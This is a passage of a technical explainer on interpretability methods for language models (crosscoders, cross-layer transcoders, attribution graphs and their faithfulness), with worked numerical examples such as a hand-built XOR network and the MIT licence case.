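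A bound could be vacuous because of the crosscoder or because of the mathematics used to prove it. Earlier proofs show how loose the mathematics alone can make a bound. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the MLP of a modular addition network as a way of approximating an integral. The explanation's actual relative error was between 0.03 and 0.05, but the bound they could prove with little computation was between 0.48 and 0.70, even for a single layer that they understood very well. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified several matrices and assumed that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. Their bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee trivial.

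A failed proof is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 small networks that learned to combine permutations. An earlier explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, even though its observations about the neurons were correct. A more complete explanation gave nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failures were networks that worked differently.

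But the crosscoder also falls short on measurements that involve no worst-case assumptions. Its reconstruction recovered only 13% of the last MLP's effect on the loss, and better mathematics would not change that. The 10% result for dominant latents doesn't depend on worst-case assumptions either. It shows that the one-latent approximation fails for the standard crosscoder, though an approximation that used several latents per neuron might succeed. The worst-case assumptions and the crosscoder therefore both contribute to the shortfall, and in the last layer the crosscoder's contribution is large. Its training loss compares reconstructions with activations at each point separately and doesn't measure whether one reconstruction leads to the next, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's step itself.

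For the earlier layers, it would help to measure the transition error on a sample of tokens and compare it with the proved bound. An error far below the bound would suggest that the mathematics is too loose, while an error close to it would suggest that the crosscoder explains the transition poorly. Gross told Filan that he would like to use proofs for the parts of a network that have a clear structure and sampling for the parts that look like noise. The result would no longer be a guarantee, since a sample can miss rare inputs on which many small errors add up.

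## What is gained when units read one layer and write only forward?

An acausal crosscoder describes layer 9 without computing it from layer 8. A forward-only dictionary comes closer to that computation, because each latent reads a single layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones. This answers the ordering objection, since once layer 8 has run, nothing in layer 20 can change the activation of a latent that reads layer 8.

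In the AND example, a forward-only dictionary couldn't contain the acausal latent $z$, because a latent that reads layer 1 can't detect $y$ and one that reads layer 2 can't write to layer 1. The ordered code is therefore the natural solution.

Ablation also becomes simpler, because researchers can compute the latent partway through a forward pass and remove it before the later layers run. They still need a method such as constrained patching to avoid double counting.

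### Hopping back to layer 1

In a weakly causal crosscoder, the latents that read layer $k$ have activations $z^k$, and a separate decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}$ for each later layer. Leaving out biases, the reconstruction of layer $l$ adds up the contributions of every latent that reads layer $l$ or an earlier one:

$$z^k = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^k h^k\big), \qquad \hat h^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l} z^k.$$

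The reconstruction is a sum, so we can divide the input to any latent that reads it into contributions from individual latents. Suppose latent $j$ reads layer 1, with an activation of 2 and the decoder vector $(0.5, 1)$ for layer 10. Latent $i$ reads layer 10 with the encoder vector $(1, 1)$. Latent $j$ contributes $2 \times (0.5 + 1) = 3$ to latent $i$'s input. If that input totals 4, three quarters of it comes from $j$. Lindsey and colleagues call this step "hopping back", since it traces an effect at layer 10 directly to something computed at layer 1.

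The hop is safe if layer 1 wrote the feature and the stream only carried it to layer 10. But training fits the decoder for layer 10 to whatever tends to be in the stream there when $j$ is active, including anything that layers 2 to 10 added. In the hop, all of that counts as $j$'s effect, so real steps can be skipped. Lindsey and colleagues found that forward-only crosscoders helped simplify their diagrams, but left open how faithful the simplified diagrams were.

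### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) separates what the residual stream carries from what the MLPs add. Its latents read the residual stream but predict only MLP outputs, so the network's own residual connections and attention still carry information through the network.

Ameisen and colleagues give each layer its own set of latents. If $x^l$ is the residual stream that the latents in layer $l$ read and $y^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP, then

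$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l\big), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l} a^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 stays at 0.6 and an input of 0.4 becomes 0.

A latent needs decoders for later MLPs even though the stream preserves what earlier layers wrote, possibly because the stream's vector gets longer with depth, in many models exponentially. Each layer divides its input by a measure of the vector's length, so an old feature becomes smaller relative to everything else unless later MLPs add to it. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their 18-layer research model. A CLT can represent the original feature and all the later additions with one latent, while per-layer transcoders, or PLTs, need a latent for each.

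Training minimises

$$\sum_l \|\hat y^l - y^l\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^l\|\,a_i^l\big),$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^l\|$ is the joint length of all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. If $c$ times the joint length is 1, an activation of 0.1 costs about 0.1, an activation of 1 costs 0.76, and activations of 3 and 30 both cost about 1, all before multiplying by $\lambda$. The penalty thus comes close to counting the active latents, whereas a plain sum would charge ten times as much for 30 as for 3.

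The drawback of a CLT is its size. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so its CLT has 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices. PLTs would have 17 of each.

### Running the network on latents

A CLT that predicts every MLP output can replace the MLPs. In this replacement model, attention works as usual, but the CLT supplies each MLP's output. This is a demanding test because the CLT was trained on the original network's activations and now receives activations altered by its own errors.

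The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token. Its replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a higher rate than PLTs achieved. The prompts were hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial tokens. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts can't by itself explain the original's behaviour.

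To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers by which it normalises each vector, and the CLT's error at each layer and token. The local model keeps these as constants. If an MLP's true output along some direction is 5 and the CLT gives 4.2, the local model always adds 0.8. By construction, it reproduces the original network's activations and output exactly on that prompt, as a crosscoder with error terms does. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

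### Calculating one edge

With those quantities held constant, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. Everything between two latents consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the direct effect of one on the other is easy to state. For a source latent $s$ that reads layer $\ell_s$ and a target latent $t$ that reads layer $\ell_t$, it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

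The matrix $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ describes how residual connections and the recorded attention patterns carry a vector from the source's token after layer $\ell$ to the target's token at layer $\ell_t$.

Suppose the source reads layer 1 and has an activation of 2, and the target reads layer 4 with the encoder vector $(1, 2)$. The decoder vectors below are invented, and all normalising constants are 1.

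| MLP output that the source writes to | Source's decoder vector | Dot product with target's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | $(0.5,\ 0)$ | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 | $(0.3,\ 0.1)$ | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ | 1.0 |

If both latents are at the same token and only the residual connections link them, the edge is $2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) = 4$. A PLT latent with the same first decoder vector would write only to layer 1, so its edge would be 1. The remaining 3 would have to come through other latents in layers 2 and 3.

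Now suppose the target is at a later token, and one attention head in layer 3 is the only link between it and the source. The head gives the source's token a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector at that token without changing its direction. Attention runs before the MLP within a layer, so the head carries what the source wrote to layers 1 and 2 but not to layer 3. The edge is $2 \times 0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 1$.

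The full set of edges for a prompt is its attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the CLT's errors and the model's scores for possible next tokens. If three other edges of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 lead to the target above, its input is exactly $1 + 0.5 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 1.6$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backwards stops at them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how one backward pass through the network gives all the edges into a given latent. Earlier methods either ran the model once for each ablated latent or used rougher gradient estimates.

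The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, has one path that computes the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. The latents for the sum's last digit weakened, but those for its approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, from 6 + 6. The graph therefore correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size, but it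 didn't fully predict the effect of disrupting the last-digit path.

### Shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a CLT and from PLTs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents in total:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Average path length is measured in edges, with more weight on paths that have more influence. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is calculated over whole paths, as the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

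The CLT's large advantage in replacement score comes almost entirely from its shorter paths, since the two dictionaries are nearly equal at any single step. If each CLT edge has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 edges avoids them with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the PLTs, the same rough calculation with a 78% chance and 3.7 edges gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured scores.

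The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows why the CLT's paths are shorter. The PLT graph contains a path of length 7 consisting only of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them all with latents that read layer 1. This also makes the graph more robust, because a PLT path breaks if the dictionary lacks a latent for even one step.

Later comparisons found smaller differences. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated the method on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. In image models, according to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two performed very similarly when they replaced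 the MLPs, and both did worse when they replaced every layer at once.

The replacement score measures reconstruction rather than how well the replacement model works, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The paper instead measures replacement by how closely the new model's predictions match the original's. Predictions can get closer to the original's while the replacement score falls. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original's predictions, the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

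### Do changes spread in the same way?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it explains the original network only to the extent that both respond alike to the same changes. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers in the original network. They compared the effects on later latents with the graph's influence value for each pair and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which latents will respond most. However, direct effects are almost certain to agree when attention is held constant, which must raise the correlation somewhat.

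They also compared the two models as wholes by making the same change in both, subtracting the ordinary activations, and measuring how closely the resulting changes matched at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Even with perfect scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the local model seems to get the size of the change about right at that layer, but its direction only roughly.

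The errors compound over further layers. The direction gets gradually less accurate, while the size can end up badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is holding normalisation constant. In the original network, a change that lengthens a vector also increases the number that the next layer divides it by, which limits the growth. The local model keeps that number fixed, so it lacks this limit. Both models in this test used fixed attention patterns, so the test couldn't detect any error from holding attention constant.

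Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had about the same cosine similarity as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their squared error was lower one layer later but grew slightly faster after that. Like the CLT, PLTs respect the order of the layers. Writing to several later layers gives shorter explanations, but these tests don't show that those explanations are more accurate.

### Why did the model attend there?

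An attribution graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but it doesn't show why attention moved that information rather than something else, because the graph holds attention patterns constant. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for prompts like these.

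Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the gap. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors through a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. If SAEs describe both vectors as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

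Here $q$ is the token that attends and $k$ is the token it may attend to. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the product of the decoder vectors through the matrix is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward had high scores partly because of latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these latents from the "Sally" side of the calculation in 3% to 10% of heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads responded to a correct-answer latent on the text of option B.

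The method explains attention scores better than attention itself, because how much a head attends to a token depends on that token's score relative to the others. It also loses some of the advantages of CLTs. The number of routes through attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. So that no edge involves more than one head, Kamath and colleagues went back to separate SAEs on the residual stream at each layer. As a result, their graphs have longer paths, and edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for one prompt. They say the method extends easily to weakly causal crosscoders.

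A sparse dictionary can also replace attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which approximates an attention layer with thousands of small heads that are rarely active and each write along a single direction. The research group OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, can now produce graphs from this combination for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

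One can also change the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention links disappeared. Accounting for 90% of an average edge in the graph then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. Those graphs explain the modified GPT-2, which may not work the same way as the original.

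### Larger dictionaries at lower cost

Early CLTs came largely from big laboratories because training them takes so much compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version, on three times as many tokens, would take about 3,844 hours.

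Open tools have since spread the method. The circuit-tracer library works with both CLTs and PLTs, and Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 predicts a later year than the one in the prompt. It found interpretable structure that differed in some ways from the mechanism an earlier study had identified by other methods.

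*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open library that covers the whole process, from training to finished graphs. The team used eight H100s to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers and 300 million tokens of text. Compressing the activations using 8-bit numbers cut their storage from about 20 terabytes to 4. The team reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These aren't directly comparable with the 0.61 and 0.80 for the 18-layer model, because the scores depend on the model and the prompts. The graphs still hold attention constant. Training a CLT directly for a high replacement score gave unstable and noisy results, so the library continues to train for accurate reconstruction.

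*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how a CLT decides which latents are active. The tanh penalty only indirectly controls how many are active, and finding the right strength can take several expensive training runs. An ordinary TopK rule fixes the number in each layer, but some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. Cross-Layer TopK sets one total for each token and keeps the latents with the largest outputs, whichever layers they belong to.

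In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported the following results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. All four CLTs had 32,768 latents per layer, and the JumpReLU version used a penalty with a target of 360 active latents.

| Method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
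| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The improvement over ordinary TopK is small in reconstruction and clearer in replacement score. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. More active latents create more paths that avoid the error nodes, so replacement scores, like reconstruction errors, are hard to compare between dictionaries with different L0 values. Zhuo and colleagues evaluated only reconstruction, graph scores and training cost, and did not test whether the higher-scoring graphs predict the effects of interventions more accurately.

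A fixed total also makes it easier to skip inactive latents, and this change cut the time per training step from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued far beyond the sizes tested, halving the unexplained variance through size alone would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

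When the number of active latents could vary by layer, training put most of them in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active latents, more than its difficulty would suggest, probably because latents there can write to almost every later layer. The last layer averaged 0.9, so much of its reconstruction must come from latents that read earlier layers. An attribution graph will therefore attribute work done by the network's last MLP to those latents.

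## Can a dictionary in the right order still tell the wrong causal story?

A dictionary in the right order can still give the wrong causal account, and the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is a likely example. In the per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw a chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapses into layer 1. They also saw the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this reinforcement, although all its arrows point forwards.

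The two graphs predict different results if we remove the Denmark feature halfway through the network. If the exchange is real, the Copenhagen feature should be weaker in later layers. If the CLT graph is right, the Copenhagen feature should stay the same, because latents that read layer 1 have already fixed what they will add to every later layer.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a dictionary computes its outputs by the same steps as the network. Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error on the training data can be unfaithful. If the network has the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt.

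Olah gives a reason to think that a transcoder's computation can't differ much from the network's. A transcoder has to match the network after every layer, with only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for a CLT, which also has to match every layer but can compute layer 10's output from layer 1 instead of layer 9. It could be like a program that produces each half-sorted list from the unsorted original. Every list would be correct, but we wouldn't learn how one list leads to the next.

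### Two steps in the network, one in the CLT

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. The researchers set the weights themselves, so they knew the right explanation in advance. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

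There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

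$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the correct values to both layers. The other four each detect that a pair is equal and cancel the intermediate values for that pair. A graph drawn from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs straight to i, and none from e, f, g or h.

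Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they recovered the right structure. Their second-layer latents read only the four intermediate values, even though a, b, c and d were still in the stream and could have served as a shortcut there too.

Leaving out the cancelling latents, we can write the CLT's shortcut as a sum of four terms such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each input with a true answer. It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. The first three rows below are ordinary inputs, and the last has a value that never occurred in training:

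| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | Network's i | Shortcut's i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, a and b differ by so much that e reaches 2, which is enough to activate the second-layer neuron without a contribution from c and d. The shortcut has no intermediate value that can grow like this, so it gives the wrong output.

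### Why training favours the shortcut

A single wide layer can approximate a function that a network computes in several steps, but it usually needs many more neurons. In the XOR network, the one-step shortcut needs four latents to produce i, while the two-step version needs only one. But the sparsity penalty applies only to active latents, and at most one of those four is active on any ordinary input, so a large dictionary can hold many such special cases at no extra penalty.

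Training also penalises a latent very little for writing to additional layers. If training only limits the number of active latents, extra decoder vectors add no penalty. Ameisen and colleagues instead penalise the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors. Before the tanh, a latent that writes equally to $N$ layers therefore has a penalty of about $\sqrt{N}$, compared with $N$ for $N$ separate latents.

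The researchers who built the XOR network suggested adding up the decoder lengths instead, and considered this the most promising remedy to try first. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, it made little difference to the spread of active latents across layers. The tanh may explain why. Take four layers, decoder vectors of length 1, and an activation and constant that are both 1:

| | Before the tanh | After the tanh |
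|---|---|---|
| One latent, joint length | 2 | 0.96 |
| One latent, summed lengths | 4 | 1.00 |
| Four separate latents | 4 | 3.05 |

Before the tanh, summing removes the advantage of the single latent. After the tanh, the single latent's penalty is still only about a third as large as that of the separate latents, because the tanh limits each latent's penalty to 1 however much it writes. Summing matters more for weak latents. With an activation of 0.1, the penalty after the tanh is 0.20 for the single latent without summing, 0.38 for the single latent with summing, and 0.40 for the separate latents. Even then, summing only brings the two options close to a tie and doesn't make training favor the true steps.

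Another possible remedy is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, which would also save a lot of compute. A latent in layer 1 could no longer write directly to layer 30. But the window would still allow a shortcut between the two steps of the XOR network, because they are in neighbouring layers. The researchers also considered penalising an uneven spread of active latents across layers, but this could make the CLT learn spurious latents for a layer that does very little.

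### Signs of shortcuts in language models

For language models, nobody has a list of the true steps to compare with, so the evidence is less direct. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The PLTs, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance comes from the CLT's design and not just from differences between the layers' activations.

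We would expect this if early latents were replacing later ones. But a perfectly faithful CLT could show some imbalance too, because it needs only one early latent for a feature that later MLPs amplify. The number of active latents measures how much the CLT has merged, but not whether the merging was correct. The pattern also depends on the training method. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained with a single limit across layers, most active latents were in the middle layers, though the last layer had hardly any.

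The second comparison used Gemma 2 2B, for which a CLT and a set of PLTs were already public. The researchers made attribution graphs for several dozen prompts and added up the positive contributions to the predicted token, layer by layer. With the PLTs, the total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. Different teams trained these dictionaries, so the CLT's ability to write across layers may not be the only cause of the difference.

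### Two accounts of one licence

The two dictionaries also gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a short text included with much open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine to produce this word. One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The model therefore seems to use general grammar, with a small memorised correction that favours this verb.

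The CLT graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the text. It also has a latent that promotes "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to latents in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are active almost all the time. The researchers could not find counterparts to the latents for present-tense verbs.

The researchers then checked whether those PLT latents do anything outside the licence. The latents activated where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Setting the latents to moderately negative values made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same change shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

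These experiments changed the real network, so they show that it responds to the directions the PLTs found. This makes it hard to dismiss the verb latents as an invention of the PLTs and counts against the CLT's simpler account. But a network can respond when an experiment changes a direction without relying on that direction to recall the licence. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma might use a shallow lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLTs would have added steps that don't exist. This CLT may also have happened to miss one feature, as any dictionary can. The researchers have found that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, for reasons they can't yet explain, so the licence may be an unusually hard case.

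### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

Some researchers care about faithfulness only when it affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. For them, the XOR experiment would be more convincing if the CLT also gave wrong answers outside its training data. The simplified shortcut does give wrong answers there, for example on the input with a value of 2.

A stricter view is that two mechanisms can differ even if their outputs always agree. One program might multiply 6 by 7 by adding 6 seven times, and another might use the method taught in schools. Both would give the same answer for any pair of whole numbers, but an explanation of one would be false of the other. On this view, a CLT that computed XOR correctly for every input in one step would still be wrong about a network that computes it in two.

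In practice the two views differ less than they seem to, because an ablation also puts a network into an unusual state. A graph used to decide which latent to remove has to be right about the intermediate steps, even if every input is ordinary text. In the XOR network, holding e at 0 changes the answer from true to false when a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. The shortcut computes i directly from the inputs, so it predicts that the answer will stay true.

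### A transcoder that memorises what the network doesn't

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah's example is a one-layer network that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each number:

$$|x_j| = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

Most of the training inputs are sparse, with some entries drawn at random between −1 and 1 and the rest set to zero. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two units per entry that the network has.

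Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, $p$, has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The network treats it like any other input, but the transcoder learned a new latent that is active on $p$ and writes out all of $p$ at once:

$$p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The transcoder's ordinary latents for the three entries also shifted so that they no longer activate on $p$. One latent now activates there instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty on every copy of the repeated input. Olah calls such latents "datapoint features". They depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training favours sparsity, so neither factor is enough alone.

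For example, let $\lambda$ be 1 and $b$ be 2. On $p$, the latent's activation is $1+1+1-2 = 1$, and the output is correct. If the third entry falls to 0.5, the activation falls to 0.5, and the latent writes 0.5 to all three entries, but the network's output would be 1, 1 and 0.5. Unless other latents make up the difference, the transcoder gets the first two entries wrong because the third changed.

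Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and a language model is far more complicated than this network. Still, the same problem could plausibly arise with the MIT licence, which must appear word for word in many documents. Training on such text favours a dictionary that memorises the licence, whether or not the network did. This applies to both kinds of transcoder, but more strongly to a CLT, because a latent that memorises the licence can replace the active latents of many layers.

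### Matching how outputs respond to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. For the first three entries, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

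Each output depends only on its own input in the network, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. The outputs are identical at this point, but the Jacobians show that the mechanisms differ. Jacobians are a fairly natural way to compare mechanisms because they stay the same under weight changes that don't affect what a layer computes, such as reordering its neurons.

Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two tables:

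$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Here the six entries off the diagonal each differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. The full tables would take a great deal of compute for a large model, but we can estimate the penalty with much less by picking a random direction $v$ and comparing only $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{TC}}v$. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, the squared difference between these two vectors is 6 on average, the same as for the full tables.

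In the toy model, the added penalty removed the memorised latent, although the latents for the three entries remained slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty artificially, using latents with large weights and very negative biases that affect the derivatives a lot while barely activating. Olah also notes that matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, only one main direction in the Jacobian belongs to that feature. The other nine are side effects of superposition that an explanation should leave out.

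It isn't obvious how to use the method on a CLT. We could compare derivatives one layer at a time. In the XOR network, i depends on e, f, g and h, but the CLT has no active latents in the second layer, so this would expose the mismatch. But it would also penalise a legitimate use of a CLT. If layers 8 and 9 compute a feature jointly, a latent that reads layer 8 can correctly write to both, but it won't respond to changes in layer 9's input.

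The alternative is to compare derivatives over both layers together, from the original inputs to the final output. This fails on the XOR network. When a is 1, b is −1, c is 1 and d is −1, the active neurons are e, g and i, and the network's formula simplifies to

$$(a-b-1)+(c-d-1)-1 = a-b+c-d-3,$$

which is exactly what the shortcut computes. Their derivatives are therefore identical. The same holds for the other three inputs with a true answer, and both sets of derivatives are zero when neither pair differs. On the remaining eight inputs, the second-layer neuron sits exactly at its threshold, where the derivative isn't defined.

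*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how well the Jacobians agree in real models, using a score that is 1 when two Jacobians have the same pattern. For a per-layer transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the score was only about 0.3. Most of that agreement came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in the MLP. Those latents reached about the same score on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05.

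The researchers then looked at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled that of any neuron in the layer it read, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that connections across layers are not faithful. But this evidence is incomplete because they didn't measure Jacobians for the CLTs. The weak resemblance could also come from genuine cross-layer superposition, since a latent for a feature that several layers compute jointly could combine many neurons and match none of them closely.

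### Breaking the handoff

A more direct way to tell joint computation from a multi-step circuit is to break the connection between the layers and see whether the second layer still makes its contribution. In joint computation, it would.

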